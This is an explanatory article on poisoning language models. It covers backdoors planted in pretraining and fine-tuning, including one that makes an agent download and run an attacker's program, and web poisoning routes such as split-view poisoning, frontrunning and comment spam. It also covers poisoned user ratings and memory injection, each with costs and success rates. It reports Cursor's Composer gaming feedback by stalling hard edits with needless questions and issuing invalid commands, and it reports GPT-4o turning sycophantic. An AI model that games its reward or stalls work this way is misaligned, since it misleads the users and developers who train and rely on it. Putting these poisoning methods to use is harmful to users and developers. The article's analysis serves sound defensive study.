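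Sometimes volunteers provide the volume for free. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to push down its ranking. He doesn't say how far it fell. As with Tay a year earlier, a forum could supply a crowd in a few hours. Limiting each person to one rating would have done little to stop the attack, since the raters were real people.

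## Language models tuned on user ratings

Chatbots collect ratings too, and companies can use them to train the next version of a model. A user who rates a chatbot's answer has less control than a spammer who votes on their own mail, because the model wrote the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason people have considered training on ratings fairly safe. People have also assumed that one person's ratings would have little effect among everyone else's, and that preference tuning changes the tone of a model's answers more than their factual content. The paper tests these assumptions with an attack that needs only prompts and ratings.

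### From a thumbs-up to new weights

The older way to do preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

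Both methods need comparisons between answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can use such ratings directly. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

KTO starts by making a frozen copy of the model. For each rated answer, it measures how much more likely the model has become to write that answer than the frozen copy is:

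*r* = log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*_ref(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *π* is the model in training, and *π*_ref is the frozen copy. *r* is 0 if the answer is as likely as before and about 0.69 if it has become twice as likely.

KTO then subtracts a baseline, *z*₀, which estimates how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy in general. The loss for one rating, in the form that Hillel and colleagues use, is

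loss = 1 − *σ*(*fβ*(*r* − *z*₀))

The rating *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The logistic function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β*, often 0.1, controls how quickly it levels off. Training reduces the loss, which makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

With learning rate *η*, a single thumbs-up changes the weights by

Δ*w* = *ηβσ*(*u*)(1 − *σ*(*u*)) ∇log *π*(*y*|*x*), where *u* = *β*(*r* − *z*₀)

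The last term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The factor *σ*(*u*)(1 − *σ*(*u*)) is largest when *u* = 0 and shrinks towards zero as *u* becomes very large or very negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO therefore ignores some noisy feedback. If an upvoted answer has become far less likely during training, the rating loses its influence, and it may have been a mistake. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore some correct but difficult examples for the same reason.

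This gives little protection against a deliberately false rating. At the start of an update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so *r* and *z*₀ are 0 for every answer and a dishonest rating gets the same factor as an honest one. The factor also shrinks slowly as an answer becomes more likely. With *β* = 0.1 and *z*₀ still at 0, the factor for an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely is 79 per cent of its starting value.

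An operator can make the problem worse by correcting for an imbalance in the ratings. If there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. That makes sense for honest ratings, but it would also give 200 thumbs-up from an attacker as much weight as 2,000 to 3,000 thumbs-down.

### Why the attack uses random answers

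The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* asks the model to reply with either a true statement or a false one, chosen at random. The attacker then gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. When the operator trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and it can also do so when other people ask about the subject normally. In a second version, the attacker's request also includes the ordinary question, so that training connects the false answer to it.

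Hillel and colleagues say that telling the model to repeat the false statement every time, as Tay's users did, would provide too little training signal. They also say that they choose prompts for which *r* starts near zero, but *r* starts at zero for every answer. The randomness must therefore matter through the other term, ∇log *π*.

Suppose that a model can give only two answers, and that a single adjustable score determines the probability *p* of the false one. A thumbs-up on the false answer raises the score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model always gives the false answer on request, *p* is 1 and the thumbs-up has no effect. If the model almost never gives it, a thumbs-up would have a strong effect, but the attacker rarely gets to click it. On average, each attempt therefore raises the score in proportion to

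*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears adds the same amount again. A model that is evenly split between the two answers is therefore about 25 times as useful to the attacker as one that nearly always gives the same answer.

Current models often follow such requests. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time, in five trials of 30 samples each. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 46.67 and 68 per cent of the time respectively. The GPT-5 trials tested only whether the model would comply, because outsiders cannot retrain it. At these rates, an attacker would need roughly 290 to 470 attempts to collect 200 thumbs-up on the false answer.

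### Two hundred poisoned ratings

In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. A script assembled the attacker's prompts, answers and votes, so the experiment simulated a feedback system rather than using a live one. The false claim was that the wag, an invented creature, is an animal from the African jungle.

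They then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one treating the wag as real and one not.

| Source of the poisoned examples | Tests in which the model chose the planted claim |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Ratings of random answers | 51% |
| Ratings of random answers, with the ordinary question added | 65% |
| Training answers written by the attacker | 97% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent before training. An operator who checked only general ability would probably have released the model.

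The rise from 5 to 51 per cent is large, but random guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent. The simpler attack may therefore have only made Zephyr uncertain whether wags exist. The 65 per cent result is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false claim.

Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's task easier, because the false claim is already one of the options. When the researchers asked what a wag is without answer options, the model went back to its old answers in every run with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40 per cent of them were poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the planted claim in 16 per cent of its answers. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster gives 11 per cent for a large training run. But an attacker who could write the training answers needed only 200 examples to make the model give the false claim in 93 per cent of open-ended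 answers.

The attack did better with insecure code. Hillel and colleagues rewarded programs that do not check that a website is genuine, which would let someone intercept data. With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the model chose the insecure program in 53 per cent of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60 per cent of open-ended ones. They suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. This is plausible because, unlike wags, which do not appear anywhere, examples of this shortcut are common in public code.

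The training settings may also have exaggerated the effect of each rating. The learning rate for the multiple-choice tests was 0.0001, twenty times the starting value Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, including for the kind of training used here, which adjusts a small set of added weights. For the open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.00002 and went through the data three times to prevent the model from collapsing. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test could therefore come from the training rather than the questions.

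### Adding ordinary ratings

A set of 2,000 ratings is tiny for a popular chatbot, so it matters whether 200 poisoned ratings would still work among many more honest ones. Hillel and colleagues investigated this with false financial news, such as a claim that a stock index had fallen 9 per cent in a day. With 1,000 poisoned ratings and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news in 85 per cent of tests. With 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary ratings, it did so in 73 per cent. (The text of the paper gives the ratio in the second case as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

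Without any poison, the model chose the false news in up to 34 per cent of tests. The attack raised that rate by about 51 percentage points with 2,000 ordinary ratings and 39 points with 10,000. Using five times as much ordinary data reduced the effect by roughly a quarter, although the poisoned share fell from 33 to 9 per cent.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. They suggest that poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel out the poisoned ones. They also cite a similar finding about poisoned training documents.

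The training method would help produce this result. The multiple-choice models went through the data once, in batches of 33. Adding ordinary ratings increases the number of batches, but each poisoned rating still appears once and makes up one thirty-third of its batch. The total contribution of 1,000 poisoned ratings to the model's updates is therefore about the same whether training takes 91 updates, for 3,000 ratings, or 333, for 11,000. If the operator increased the batch size along with the data and kept the learning rate and number of updates the same, each poisoned rating would contribute less.

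The ordinary ratings also did unusually little to offset the attacker's. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so those ratings probably changed it less than new ones would have. None of them was about wags, so although the attacker supplied 10 per cent of all the ratings in the first experiment, that included every rating about wags, much as the spammer in the earlier example supplied most of the emails containing "Henderson".

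Honest ratings on the same subject should protect against the attack better. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers to a prompt, KTO makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other answer, if it weights thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally. An attacker could easily supply most of the ratings about an obscure local company, but not about the capital of France.

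### Can one user do it?

*LLM Hypnosis* shows that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes" to a model, according to its abstract for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One person could supply the ratings, since 470 attempts at one a minute would take less than eight hours, and a script would be faster.

But the experiments do not show that one person could do this to a large commercial service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week. An attacker would need to add about 55,600 to supply 10 per cent of the total, and 200 would make up only 0.04 per cent. Those 200 might still have some effect if the number of poisoned ratings matters rather than their share, but the largest test of dilution used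 only 10,000 ordinary ratings, a fiftieth of 500,000.

The experiments also assumed that every poisoned rating would reach the training data. A real service might limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, discard near-identical prompts or look for hostile raters, as Meta did with its chatbot BlenderBot 3. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate.

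"Persistent" is also a stronger word than the results support. The false answers survived into new conversations, which distinguishes the attack from prompt injection. However, the researchers tested the models after the poisoned update and did not then train them on clean ratings, so the false claim might disappear after the next update or last through many.

One person with a few hundred ratings could more plausibly change a small company's chatbot if the company retrains it on a few thousand ratings and doesn't check them. The person wouldn't have to keep up the attack, because all the ratings could go into a single update.

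### Other methods of preference tuning

Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on the invented animals with DPO, again poisoning 10 per cent of 2,000 examples. They report an effect in 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests "relative to" the untrained model and in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. It is not clear whether the 11 per cent is the new rate or the increase. On either reading, it is far below the 51 or 65 per cent under KTO, although they describe the effects as comparable.

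The DPO result shows that the weakness isn't confined to one loss function, but it also suggests that the choice of training method can greatly affect how much poisoned data an attacker needs. DPO trains on comparisons between answers, so a service using it couldn't train on a single thumbs-up unless the operator paired the rated answer with another one.

Attackers who can edit the stored preference data seem to need less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and an attack that manipulated models by reversing 0.3 per cent of the preference labels. Both figures apply better to someone inside the data pipeline, or a dishonest contractor, than to an ordinary user.

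### Poisoning the prompts

In RLHF, a user can influence training without rating anything. During the last stage, the language model answers a set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI took these prompts from users. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether malicious prompts alone could plant a backdoor.

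The attack exploits errors in the reward model, which gives some toxic answers high scores because it fails to detect that they are toxic. The attacker looks for prompts that produce such answers and adds a trigger to them, here the name of a political figure. During training, the language model gives a toxic answer, receives a high reward and becomes more likely to be toxic when the name appears. Prompts without the name still train it to be polite.

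Chen and colleagues either selected prompts from an existing collection or built them with an algorithm. They did this using GPT-2, an older, publicly available model, and a separate reward model, so the attacker did not need access to the target system. The attacker also had no control over the answers or their scores.

The training set had 4,000 prompts, so a 1 per cent share was 40. The trained models responded to 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for toxicity. With the constructed prompts, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.078 without the politician's name and 0.254 with it. The untouched model averaged 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. Selected prompts were much less effective, and at a 1 per cent share the name raised toxicity by only 26.5 per cent.

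Forty prompts are slightly more than the 37.56 that the average InstructGPT user contributed. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would take 2 to 10 attackers to supply 1 per cent of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. At the average user's rate, supplying 1 per cent of a million prompts would take about 266 people, although a determined attacker could write more than the average user.

This attack uses even fewer poisoned items than *LLM Hypnosis*, but the result is more modest. The model became more toxic on average when given an abusive comment along with the politician's name. Its responses to friendly questions about the politician might have changed much less. The reward models were simple classifiers for toxicity or positive sentiment. A company that scored answers in several ways would be harder to fool, because a toxic answer would have to do well on the combined score.

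### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combines several signals when it trains ChatGPT's models, including measures of whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal affects the result. Users' ratings were a new signal in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may like a flattering answer when they read it and only later realise that it was bad advice. Their ratings are sincere, so a search for hostile raters would not flag these ratings. In its later account, OpenAI added that ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

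Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

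The A/B tests had a built-in weakness because one of their measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on ratings makes a model flatter people, and people rate flattery highly, the fault will look like an improvement in a test based on ratings. Such a test could also miss a poisoned model whose false answers are rare or sound convincing.

OpenAI has not said how many ratings went into the update, how much weight they had, or how the model would have behaved without them. The weight matters as much as the number, since doubling the weight doubles the influence of every rating.

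Late on the Sunday after the release, before it had replaced the model, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. It said this removed much of the harm. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat faults in personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, and to let some users try new versions earlier.

### Products that learn from their users

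In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, its staff had time to try each new version, though in April they did not act on their doubts. Some makers of programming tools now update their models much more often.

Cursor described its five-hourly updates in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. It trains Composer on what users do after the model acts, so an attacker might not need a rating button. They could ask for code, keep an insecure version and carry on as if satisfied. According to daily.dev, Cursor found that after this kind of training, users kept 2.28 per cent more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

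These measures can reward the wrong behaviour even if all the users are honest. Besides issuing invalid commands to avoid a penalty, Composer learned to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it could not be penalized for edits it never made.

Cursor's pre-release tests would catch a model that had become much worse at programming. They would catch a specific insecure coding habit only if one of them tested for it, because general ability may hardly change, as in the Zephyr experiment.

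If an average session were 10,000 tokens, a 2-billion-token update of Composer would cover 200,000 sessions, and 200 hostile sessions would be only 0.1 per cent of the total. However, the attacker could try again every five hours and see whether the new version behaved differently.

It is unclear whether Cursor updates newer versions of Composer as often. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and attributes Composer's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

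Cognition, which makes the Windsurf programming tool, also says that feedback from real users drives its training runs. That could mean it trains directly on their sessions, or that its engineers study users' problems and then change the training. In one example it gives, the engineers noticed that the model lacked tools for navigating code, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained the model. Feedback that engineers review first would be harder for an attacker to exploit, because a person decides what the model should learn from it.

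## Language models trained on planted documents

Language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, so anyone with a website can add to a chatbot's training data without ever using the chatbot. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model practises predicting the next token across billions or trillions of tokens. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model.

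In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. Their results are the strongest evidence that an attacker doesn't always need a large share of the data.

### 250 documents at every size

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a made-up tag) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also trained versions of the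 two smallest models on half and double the usual data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *T* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as one picked from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

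The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

| Model | Training tokens | Share supplied by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

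If the attack had needed the same share of the training data at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 planted documents instead of 250. At a share of 0.1 per cent, it would have required about 155,000.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

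The number of poisoned examples needed rose when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so 50 examples in one batch would teach it less than 50 spread across 50 batches. In one test with entirely poisoned batches, it took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to plant the backdoor reliably. The figure of 250 is therefore nearly constant across model sizes for one attack, but not for poisoning in general.

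### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of example conversations to make it a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too, teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

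They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the set. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

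For this experiment they fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with *n* examples in total and *k* poisoned ones:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Solving for *k* shows that it grows extremely slowly, with log log *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80 per cent success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data equally well, so this one is not a reliable basis for predicting results for a training set of a billion examples. For pretraining, their best formula did not include the size of the dataset.

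An outsider who publishes web pages usually can't poison fine-tuning data, because developers commission or select most of it themselves, so a dishonest contractor is the more likely attacker.

### Why a rare trigger needs so little poison

When a model learns to predict what follows a phrase, the documents that matter most are those containing that phrase. Suppose an attacker plants *k* documents about something and a fraction *q* of the *N* clean documents deal with the same thing. The attacker's share of the relevant text is then

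*k*/(*k* + *qN*)

If the attacker invents the trigger, *q* is zero, so the share is 100 per cent however large *N* becomes. The share falls as the collection grows for any subject people already write about.

| What the 250 planted documents are about | Share of relevant text among 10 million clean documents | Share among 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An invented trigger | 100% | 100% |
| A subject in 1 of every 10 million documents | 99.6% | 20% |
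| A subject in 1 of every 10,000 documents | 20% | 0.025% |

The spam filter that learned to distrust the name "Henderson" had the same weakness.

The formula leaves out how models generalise from related text, and it doesn't explain why 100 documents failed even though they also supplied all the text about the trigger. They probably failed because each update changes the weights only slightly, so the model must be trained on the trigger repeatedly before the association becomes strong. Ordinary documents do little to reverse this learning because they never contain the trigger followed by sensible text.

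An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has no such advantage, since every clean document teaches the opposite. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share *ε*:

Δ ≈ *Cεᵃ*

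They prove that in a smooth mathematical model of training, *a* should normally be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and length of training. Under any such law with a positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the clean data grow, provided that *C* and *a* stay about the same.

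Changing an opinion should fall somewhere between these cases. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data with short passages that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5 per cent of the time, and the rate was 63.7 per cent when 0.001 per cent of the training tokens were poisoned.

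That share comes to about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Similar amounts of text therefore reliably produced gibberish in one experiment and modestly changed preferences in the other, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

But the preference also seems to have depended more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.01 per cent of the data for their 65-million-parameter model and 0.001 per cent for their 709-million-parameter model, which is between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens in each case. The preference shifted by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 points in the larger one, which had seen nearly eleven times as much clean text.

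The clean models preferred each brand about half the time, so there was no strong preference to overturn. The English-language web probably also has few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-covered subjects, such as whether vaccines cause autism, where an attacker would have to compete with a lot of contrary text. Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier in languages with less text online.

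### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A theoretical claim seems at first to contradict the near-constant count. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider how much poison the best possible defence could withstand. Suppose that the most efficient way of learning a task needs at least *n* clean examples to answer a particular question accurately. Given a training set of *N* examples, some of them poisoned, they conjecture that any defence can tolerate at most

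Θ(*N*/*n*)

poisoned examples and still get the answer right. The symbol Θ means "in proportion to", ignoring constant factors. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit is roughly 1,000 poisoned examples in a million and a million in a billion. The lethal dose is then a fixed share of the data, about 1/*n*.

The intuition is that if one example in every *n* is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison. The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified classification tasks but not for language models. It also assumes an attacker who knows what the clean data look like in general and can delete examples as well as add them, which someone posting web pages can't do.

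The conjecture is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, because it gives a maximum for how much poisoning the best defence could withstand, and they tested ordinary training with no defence. An undefended model can fail after 250 poisoned documents even if a perfect defence might have withstood a million.

The value of *n* also depends on the question. One task in the paper has *m* unrelated inputs, whose answers the learner can only memorise. A learner needs about *m* examples before it is likely to have seen any given input, so *n* is about *m* and the limit is about *N*/*m*, which is also the average number of times each input appears in the clean data. The attacker must therefore supply about as many false examples of an input as there are true ones. If an input never appears in clean text, a handful would be enough.

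A trigger isn't quite like that, since a good learner could infer from the rest of its training data that a strange tag is no reason to write gibberish. In that case *n* may be modest, and a good defence could resist far more than 250 documents. Wang and colleagues argue that one existing defence comes within a constant factor of the limit. It splits the data into about *N*/*n* parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so the attacker has to corrupt about half of the models. That would be very expensive for language models, because each one needs a vast amount of text. The near-constant count may therefore be a weakness of how developers train these models rather than of all learners.

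### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The German backdoor began with a success rate near 100 per cent in every version and weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiment, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero.

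Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent, and 2,000 similar examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer wouldn't need to know it, but would need to guess what kind of behaviour someone had planted.

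Later training also removed most of the brand preference. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model on ordinary conversations, the 11.2-point shift shrank to 2.3 points. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model at the highest dose.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training for a commercial assistant. They cite an earlier study in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish did survive such training, but the attackers in that study controlled 0.1 per cent of the data.

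### A backdoor that runs a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harder attack through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, using three further stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and practice on automatically scored tasks. The attacker wanted the finished agent to download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever it met the trigger.

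One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read them. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The tests used paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing a trigger and tried each request 32 times. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the malicious command at least once.

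| Model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Successful requests after all later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
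| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

At shares of 0.01 per cent and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of requests, and roughly 22 of 32,000 tries produced malicious commands. With 250 planted documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs across three model sizes.

The results at low doses are noisy. Hu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and 2,500 planted documents had slightly more effect than 50,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the table also had a smaller corpus, of 40 billion tokens. With 50,000 planted documents, the attack worked on 20.8 per cent of requests to this model, compared with 0.8 per cent for the larger one. The difference could mean the planted documents' share of the corpus matters for this attack, or it could be chance.

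These results don't refute Souly and colleagues, because the two attacks require very different outputs. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeds if the model produces almost any nonsense, while Hu and colleagues' requires the agent to reproduce an exact command containing the attacker's web address. Souly and colleagues also tested their main models straight after pretraining, on text much like the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three more stages of training, in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text.

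How the attacker wrote the documents made an even bigger difference. The results in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, success with the file path fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent at the same dose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model the rule as a fact, and that nothing in later training contradicted it.

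Later training strengthened the backdoor in some cases. With the file path and the full dose, the success rate for the largest model rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after the first round of fine-tuning, which taught the model the conversation format it needed to act on the rule. This fits the earlier results, in which fine-tuning on German questions removed the switch to German because the training contradicted it. Nothing in the agent's training contradicted the rule about file paths.

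Larger models were also easier to poison at the full dose. The file path worked on 13.1 per cent of requests at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion, although every model was trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. Results varied widely between runs, but the trend does not suggest that size alone protects a model.

### From a web page to the next model

Planting text on the web doesn't change a model that is already in use. The text can affect a new model only if the developer collects it, doesn't remove it in several rounds of filtering, and pretrains the model on it. The developer then trains the model further before releasing it.

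Getting planted documents into the training data is the best-studied step. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, described two methods. The first exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose contents users download later. An attacker can buy a listed domain that has expired and change what is there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the person who downloads from it see different pages. The second method, frontrunning, works on sites that the attacker doesn't control. Wikipedia copies its articles for download in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert text just before a page is copied. Volunteers may soon remove the text, but the copy still contains it. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team thought an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's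 text this way.

Graf and colleagues studied a less selective method, posting comments across the web. They replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the filters of an open training dataset called Dolma 3. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

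0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated posting. Most of the 190,000 pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments.

That estimate may make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues never posted on live sites, where spam filters and moderators would remove some comments. They also took the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose documents were far longer than a typical planted comment of 37.5 words. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about brands. The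 gibberish attack has the best evidence that a small number of documents is enough, but it may therefore be one of the easiest to filter out by accident.

Someone who plants pretraining data must wait for a new base model, without knowing which pages the developer collected or how it filtered them. Other attacks can work sooner: a web page that an assistant reads while answering can have an effect the same day, and poisoned ratings can enter the next round of preference tuning. Someone who poisons pretraining data can find out whether it failed only by trying the trigger on the released model, and must then wait for the next model to try again. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack of this kind.

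## Assistants that remember users or read the web

A planted document has to get through collection, filtering and several stages of training before it can influence a chatbot. Text that an assistant saves as a note or finds in a web search can influence it without going through any of these steps. The attacker doesn't have to outweigh clean training data, and one short text can be enough. People often call these attacks memory poisoning and retrieval poisoning, but they are forms of prompt injection.

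### One saved note

Planted text can get into an assistant's memory only if it first enters a conversation, either because the user types or pastes it or because the assistant reads it in an email, document or web page. The assistant then has to save something from the text. Once the software loads the saved note into later conversations, the assistant treats it as one of the user's own preferences, according to Microsoft (2026).

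The attacker therefore needs each user's assistant to save only one note, however many other messages it has handled. Many attempts may fail, but the attacker can use a single web page or email to try it on everyone who sees it. If 10,000 people click a link that delivers a one-sentence note, and 5 per cent of their assistants save it, the attacker has changed 500 people's assistants.

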